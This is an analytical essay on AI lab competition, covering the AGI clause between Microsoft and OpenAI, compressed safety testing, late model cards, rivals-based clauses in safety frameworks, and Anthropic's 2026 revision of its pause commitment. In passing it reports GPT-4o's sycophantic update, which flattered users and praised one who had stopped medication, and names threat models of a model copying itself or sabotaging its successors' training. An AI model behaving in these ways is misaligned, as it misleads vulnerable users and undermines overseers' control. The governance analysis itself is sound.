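Superintelligence also changes what labs think they are competing for, because the first one might give its owner a permanent lead, whereas lost market share can be won back. Zuckerberg called the rest of the 2020s the likely "decisive period" for the technology's path. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. He also described one scenario in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals use for training. Describing this scenario is not the same as endorsing it, but a lab that thinks a rival might try it has a strong reason to build superintelligence first.

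The argument for a decisive lead rests on automated research. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another and builds a model that makes research ten times as fast. In the three months before the second lab has an equivalent model, the leader makes thirty months' worth of ordinary progress. The second lab is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap between the two labs' best models is ten times what it was. The leader wins everything only if it can do something irreversible in those three months. Otherwise, the second lab speeds up too and stays three months behind.

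Belief in such a prize is enough to change behaviour, even if the belief is wrong. In the earlier invented example, full liability for outsiders' losses made testing the better choice. But if a lab expects to earn 20 instead of 8 by rushing alone, it keeps 14 after paying for all accidents, compared with 5 for testing, so rushing becomes the better choice. An unwritten understanding between the labs also becomes much harder to keep. Without liability, it would hold only if each lab valued the next round at least 93% as much as the present one, up from two-thirds.

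However, Altman has also publicly predicted a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, and said he wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. A lab that really expected this would have less reason to hurry than one that expected a single winner.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a contract clause that depended on the term "AGI". It begins in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end. The clause was meant to keep the most important technology out of the hands of an ordinary company. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a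 reason to dispute it, and the only definition they had to settle the matter was the one in OpenAI's charter.

According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with intelligence. A very popular product could meet it without matching people at most work, and a superhuman research model might fail to meet it if OpenAI never sold the model.

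OpenAI (2025) announced a second approach that October. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, but several other terms still depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal deployment, would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply. Confirmation of AGI before 2030 would therefore have cut off OpenAI's closest partner from its internal models just as those models became most important.

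That version lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April. The revenue payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, concludes that the panel is gone and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

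Fletcher and Khan had argued that a contractual threshold can reward delay, ambiguity and changing definitions even when the technology stays the same. The timing of OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this argument, since Brockman welcomed the AGI era a little over four months after the clause was removed, when the claim no longer affected anyone's rights. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) nonetheless connects the claim to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. If Brockman is right about AGI, the charter's promise to assist a careful rival no longer has a purpose, because no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI.

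Nothing happened in law either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) points out that American review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled on dates and a sum of money, which lawyers can check. Dates work for dividing revenue but not for safety, because a model may become dangerous before or after 2030. A safety rule needs a trigger more closely tied to the harm, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without help. The claim that Astra was AGI restricted nobody, but its "Critical" cyber rating had already delayed its release.

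### Marketing or a real plan

The change of goal may be mostly promotion even if nobody is lying. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can test such a promise now, so it can hold attention and investment much longer than ordinary hype. Its vagueness also lets different investors read different hopes into the same word, and lets the company change the word's meaning after a disappointment. This theory would predict a move from AGI to superintelligence just as AGI comes within reach.

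The circumstances of some announcements support the view that the new goal is meant partly to attract investors and researchers. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg published his letter on the day Meta announced its quarterly results. Meta's shares rose, though the results themselves could explain the rise. Meta was also offering very large pay packages to researchers at the time, and they might prefer building superintelligence to improving advertisements.

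Belsunces Gonçalves also doubted that AGI was technically feasible, but later progress has weakened that part of the argument. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, in its largest training run so far, and the model could do a good deal of professional work on a computer by itself. Spending on this scale does not show that labs expect superintelligence, since better models would pay for themselves through ordinary sales even if superintelligence never came. Decisions that make little commercial sense without superintelligence are better evidence. The founders of Safe Superintelligence gave up years of product revenue. Zuckerberg, who had long promoted open-weight models, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety risks, a change that Nolan (2025) noticed at the time in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. However,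 a company may also make such a change to stop giving its best models to competitors.

The plan to automate AI research looks real. Anthropic described it to investors in a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties, and OpenAI has already used models to help supervise training. The use of the word "superintelligence" adds little to this evidence. A lab's staffing, internal use of models and thresholds for automated research are better guides to its intentions.

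### The American order to rename AI

In late 2026 the word "superintelligence" became even less informative. On 29 September, the day companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In official American usage, the term therefore covers everything previously called AI, including systems far less capable than a person.

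Companies soon adopted the government's new term, although the order applied only to agencies. Microsoft, Meta and IBM replaced "AI" with "SI" in their October earnings releases, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026). The article interprets this as a coordinated effort to justify the next round of spending, but the companies could also have each copied the government's term in the few weeks after the order. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes Zuckerberg and Elon Musk making the same switch on their earnings calls, and objects that calling something "super" isn't evidence that it is.

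A reader of company statements now has to work out which meaning of "superintelligence" applies. When Altman wrote in 2025 of "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", he meant something that did not yet exist, but an executive who reports growing revenue from superintelligence in late 2026 may mean a chatbot. Lawmakers have a harder problem, because a law that used the government's term without its own definition could apply to every AI product on the market, even though OpenAI's later proposals for limits on superintelligence and the campaign to prohibit it both concern systems far beyond human ability.

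## Shortened safety tests and late safety reports, 2024 to 2025

As OpenAI shifted its goal from AGI to superintelligence, people who tested its models complained that they had less and less time to test each one. The best-known complaint concerns o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the same week as GPT-4.1 (Fortune, 2025).

### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

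Five days earlier, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) had described the tests, citing eight people who worked for OpenAI or for outside groups that test its models. According to TechBriefly (2025), they said OpenAI had given them "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 said the tests had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

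The sources also criticised how OpenAI tested its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had promised to fine-tune its models for some tests. This involves training them further on specialised data to see how much help they could then give with, say, a biological weapon. It takes custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee objected to testing a snapshot of a model and then releasing a later version.

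Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, largely by automating its tests. OpenAI also said that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models and that no common standard required fine-tuning. The Decoder's account of the reply does not include a different figure for the number of days of testing.

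The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent part of those six months turning a raw model into a usable product, and testers in 2022 had few ready-made tests to run. Some people outside the company also already knew o3, which OpenAI had announced on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. According to Fortune (2024), safety researchers could apply for access at once. But automation is a weak answer to the finding about GPT-4, because automated tests check for what their designers have already thought of and would probably miss an ability that takes skilled people two months to notice.

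### One week for GPT-4o

There is more on-the-record evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A Washington Post story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cites three anonymous critics and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. The representative confirmed that the team had completed its evaluations in one week. He thought a week was enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team had since agreed not to do it again.

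He also described preparations that make the week of testing look less careless. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Other testing took much longer. In its system card, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers worked with successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June. They started about two months before the launch and finished more than a month after it.

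The anonymous accounts are harsher. One of the Post's sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that staff had nine days for safety assessments, and that some worked more than 20 hours a day. Their sources said that safety teams begged Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move.

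According to the same sources, Google's schedule in effect determined the launch date. Google was due to present new AI features on 14 May, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The dates are consistent with the sources' account but don't prove it. If the account is right, OpenAI undercut Google by one day, in the sense used in Qi's model.

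Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about o3's predecessor, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Altman reportedly wanted to release it quickly to impress investors in a funding round, and the team that refines a model's answers was still working on it after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously.

### Whether the tests missed anything harmful

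A source told Kahn and colleagues that after GPT-4o launched, a safety researcher found that it might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated it "medium", and its rules at the time barred the release of any model rated higher. The company says that the later tests used a flawed method and that "medium" was correct. Outsiders cannot settle this without the test results, and nobody has shown that the model's persuasiveness caused large-scale harm.

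The evidence of harm is much stronger for an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking the truth after the user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

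OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

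OpenAI does not blame a lack of time, and a few more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. More hands-on testing might have helped, since testers had already noticed something. The larger failure was trusting a measure of what users liked over the testers' judgement, and competition for users gives a company a constant incentive to make that mistake.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if the parents are right about the rush, the single week of tests in May 2024 may not explain the death. The preparedness team was testing for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, and longer tests of this kind might not have included months of intimate conversation with a teenager. No public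 evidence connects o3's short tests with a later accident.

### The clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report and one day before it released o3, OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which makes fast testing the normal procedure. Every model it covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Slower "deep dives", which can include expert testers and laboratory studies, follow if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. OpenAI said it did this because it could now release better models more often than ever.

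The new version also includes a section on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It applies if another frontier developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, such as cybersecurity, on these conditions:

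- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

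Invented numbers can illustrate the argument for the clause. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 40%. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filters prevent few attacks but still cost money and annoy legitimate customers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this reasoning is intuitive. The clause might even discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, because it signals that any commercial advantage may not last.

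Williams and colleagues doubt, however, that a company could establish the facts, which would require knowing how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Labs find it difficult to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret. A lab that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates its safeguards will think it can safely relax its own safeguards.

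Total risk can rise even if the lab gets the facts right. Bad medical advice harms more people as a model gains users, and most of those users would never have looked for the less careful rival. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths, and small increases in risk that each seem acceptable may add up. Williams and colleagues compare the clause to an airline asking its regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more fatal accidents.

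OpenAI's last condition limits how far it could lower its safeguards. In the example, it could reduce its filters from 95% towards 40%, but would have to stay above 40%. If every lab had the same clause and obeyed it, none could use it to become the new least careful lab. But they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the lab that was already least careful, and the industry's standard would then depend on that lab.

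OpenAI's leadership can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group on whether the company has met the conditions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the chief executive can decide alone to deploy dangerous models, especially if other developers have done so, and that the framework does not guarantee evaluators enough time, resources or independence. The first claim is slightly too strong, because the board can reverse a decision. The paper is right about time, because the framework lists what OpenAI should test but sets no minimum period for testing, a gap that the testers of GPT-4o and o3 had complained about.

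Outside reactions were mixed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see an update, but criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Several experts regretted that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before release. An unnamed researcher defended the removal, arguing that persuasion is hard to measure in advance and that OpenAI can restrict political uses through its terms of service.

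Williams and colleagues found such clauses, explicit or implicit, in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's clause widened over time. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. From October 2024, it covered cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2026.

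### Reports that came after the models

Some companies released a model first and explained its safety later, or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card on 16 April, 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August, 42 days later |

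When a safety report is late, the public uses the model for weeks before outsiders can tell whether the company did the tests. But a report's publication date does not show when the tests were done or whether the testers had enough time, even when the report is punctual, as it was for o3.

The companies gave different reasons. Google labelled the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although the public could already use it. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and CyberScoop reports that the company cited its policy of reserving safety testing resources for models more powerful than the industry's best. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful new models.

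xAI's case is the most serious of these. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, dropped those thresholds.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly late to give its safety team time to investigate a last-minute concern. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, members of the team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just put new pressure on American labs' schedules. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the team was at a conference in Santa Cruz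 and worked on the problem in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. The staff offered to finish in 72 hours without sleep, but Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared.

Amodei called the delay "painful", but it seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm, since its annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in the four months to April. The story comes largely from Amodei himself and makes him look good. It also shows that Anthropic discovered a possible weapons risk only days before a planned release, and that a delay of about a week was enough only because the answer was reassuring.

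### The "code red" of December 2025

After Altman declared a code red over Gemini 3 at the beginning of December 2025, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and Pulse, a personalised daily briefing, so that more people could improve ChatGPT. It also released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, only a month after GPT-5.1. Training a model takes far longer than ten days, so the code red could have affected only the last steps before release. Those steps include safety testing, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened it.

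The alert may have had more effect on what OpenAI trained its models to do. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Altman's memo referred to training on user signals, a record of which answer people prefer when ChatGPT shows them two. The method had made GPT-4o popular, but early versions that relied on it heavily hardly improved in internal tests of science or reasoning. It is closely related to the ratings OpenAI had partly blamed for the sycophantic update in April. Under pressure from Google, the company thus returned to a kind of training it knew could go wrong, though by then it had promised to test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a launch.

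### How the written commitments scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than vague ones.

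Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored higher by adopting practices already in use.

The frameworks were especially weak at finding unfamiliar dangers. Nine companies scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. A gap of this kind allowed GPT-4o's sycophancy to reach users. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

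These scores are for written frameworks, and a company may act better or worse than its framework requires. OpenAI scored close to the top with a framework that did not promise its testers a minimum amount of time. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The specific gaps in the frameworks are therefore more informative than the ranking.

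Since January 2026, California law has required some of what companies had previously only promised. Large developers must publish a safety report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so a delay like Grok 4's could now bring a fine. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and the European code of practice. The framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped in April 2025. California's law requires developers to describe their tests but does not set how long the tests must last.

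## Anthropic's promise to pause and its later training delay

Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are modeled on the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023. In it, the company voluntarily promised to pause if its models became more capable faster than it could build safeguards for them. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, but it still delayed the training of its next model nine months later.

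### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each ASL paired a degree of danger with the precautions for it. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

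The precautions covered possessing a model as well as selling it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its systems so secure that criminals were unlikely to steal the model and governments could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, leading experts had to try to get dangerous help from it and fail. If Anthropic could not meet these conditions in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies.

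The test schedule was meant to catch a dangerous model before it was finished. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computing power it would have taken to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. It set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning level is 100. A model that just misses the warning level at 99 units would be tested again at 396, before it becomes dangerous.

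After a warning, Anthropic would continue training only if the next level's security was already in place. Otherwise it would stop and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would tightly restrict access to it, and senior staff would consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the models they already had.

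Anthropic meant the exception for an "extreme emergency" to cover cases such as a rogue state racing towards disaster. It rejected the broader excuse that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, writing in a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

### The version of February 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests, and widened the exception to cover careless rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained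 that commitment.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or delays deployment | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Rivals with weak safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to promise the strictest safeguards alone |
| Testing | Set tests at fixed intervals | No set tests, but a report on overall risk every three to six months |
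| Higher danger levels | Anthropic defines ASL-4 before it trains an ASL-3 model | No further levels, but recommendations for the whole industry |
| Money | Anthropic plans its finances to allow for a pause | No such promise |
| Outside checks | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Outsiders review its procedures about once a year, and some of its risk reports |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the trust that elects most of its members | The same |

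Anthropic would still delay if it was clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has catastrophic risk under control. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The rule follows the same logic as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the strongest team can take as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

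The company would also delay if it had strong evidence that every other developer of a highly capable model could make a convincing safety case. It would have to match them before going ahead. This is similar to the arrangement in which two labs each keep testing for as long as the other does.

Neither rule covers a close race with one careless rival. A lab has the most reason to rush in that situation, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for rewriting the policy. Even in the two situations the rules do cover, Anthropic needs good evidence about its rivals' models and safeguards, which Williams and colleagues found hard for any lab to get. Another new clause commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

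The new risk reports partly make up for this. They must cover the company's internal models if these pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous too, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A new "Frontier Safety Roadmap" lists public goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments.

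*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic gave up future safeguards but did not lower any already in place. The most important one it gave up was security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

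### The argument that stopping alone helps no one

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Duffy and Eadicicco also quote him in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lab that stopped would lose touch with the most capable models and could no longer do useful safety research on them, while the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

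Whether Kaplan is right depends on the kind of danger. One lab's pause does little against deliberate misuse, since attackers can turn to a rival's model. Harm from accidents, however, adds up across labs. In the earlier invented example, outsiders lose 10 on average if both labs rush and 5 if only one does, so a lab that tests alone helps them, though it leaves itself worse off. The policy's new category of "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model used inside a company interferes with the training of its successors, belongs with accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's own model any less likely to do this. For such risks, Kaplan's argument works only if Anthropic also makes other labs safer by staying at the frontier.

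Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave other reasons in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy. But staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well cross within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He argued that the target was so remote that it no longer motivated anyone, and that it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

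Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. Nine months after switching on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic still could not show that the risk from biological weapons was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more capable models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky thought a company that paused on evidence like this would seem to be crying wolf. This is his best argument, and the later weapons tests of Mythos Preview support it, since the median expert rating fell exactly on the threshold Anthropic had set in advance.

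Commercial pressure is more likely to have influenced the change than pressure from the American government. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion around the time of the change, and a pause that might last for years would have been hard to explain to those investors. The timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had given way to the government, because in the same week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its limits on military use. But a source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the threat and the policy change were unrelated, and the history of the drafts supports this. According to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, discussion of something like the new policy was open to staff as early as January 2025.

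### Whether the promise ever constrained anything

The critics Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. They generally did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate.

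Thomas accepted part of this, writing that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, including him, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, replied that he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move.

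A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* answered that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition they can change at any time. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they needed no policy in order to pause and would rewrite one that required a pause they disagreed with.

The record before 2026 gives this objection some support. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each danger level before training models at the level below. In May, when it needed ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4, it excluded theft by sophisticated employees from what that security had to prevent, saying that so few people could carry it out that the risk hardly changed. A forum post from the time of the model's release was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Habryka had also set up a prediction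 market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 the estimated probability was close to zero.

But the policy did change what the company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without it. The work involved production engineers, customer support and the partners who sell Claude on other platforms. Many of them had other priorities, and the policy gave them all the same requirement to meet. He is less sure that the work was the best use of their time. The promise served as a deadline for safeguards that Anthropic could build with reasonable effort. It is not known to have made the company give up anything its leaders wanted to do.

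Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly over two alternatives. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping it and later using the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk that its own models added. They also think the decision gave up something valuable. A pause by a leading lab would have been a believable sign of danger because it would have hurt the lab, and it might have moved governments to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and explains why the company is going ahead anyway will not have that effect.

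The change could also spread to Anthropic's rivals, which had copied its framework. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from March 2026, describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development pressures every company to loosen its commitments further.

### The race to the top

Kaplan's argument does not explain how a frontier lab makes its competitors safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this process a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if a developer describes the risks in detail. Good practices also attract good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. Amodei stresses that he does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

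Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he does not name the companies or practices.

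The history of the scaling policy is better evidence because outsiders can check it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. In its announcement, Anthropic counts the spread of frameworks among its successes, although Duffy and Eadicicco report that the company now suggests the race to the top did not work out. Anthropic was disappointed that the thresholds had not produced agreement about the risks and that governments had moved slowly. The practice of publishing a framework spread most easily. Stelling and colleagues scored the resulting frameworks and found that firm promises to stop had spread much less. Anthropic has since given up its own promise to stop.

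Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can pull others along more forcefully but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, it induces its rivals to race too. That would be worthwhile only if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate. Amodei says that a company that is not in front can still pull others along, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could have much of the benefit without pushing the frontier. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

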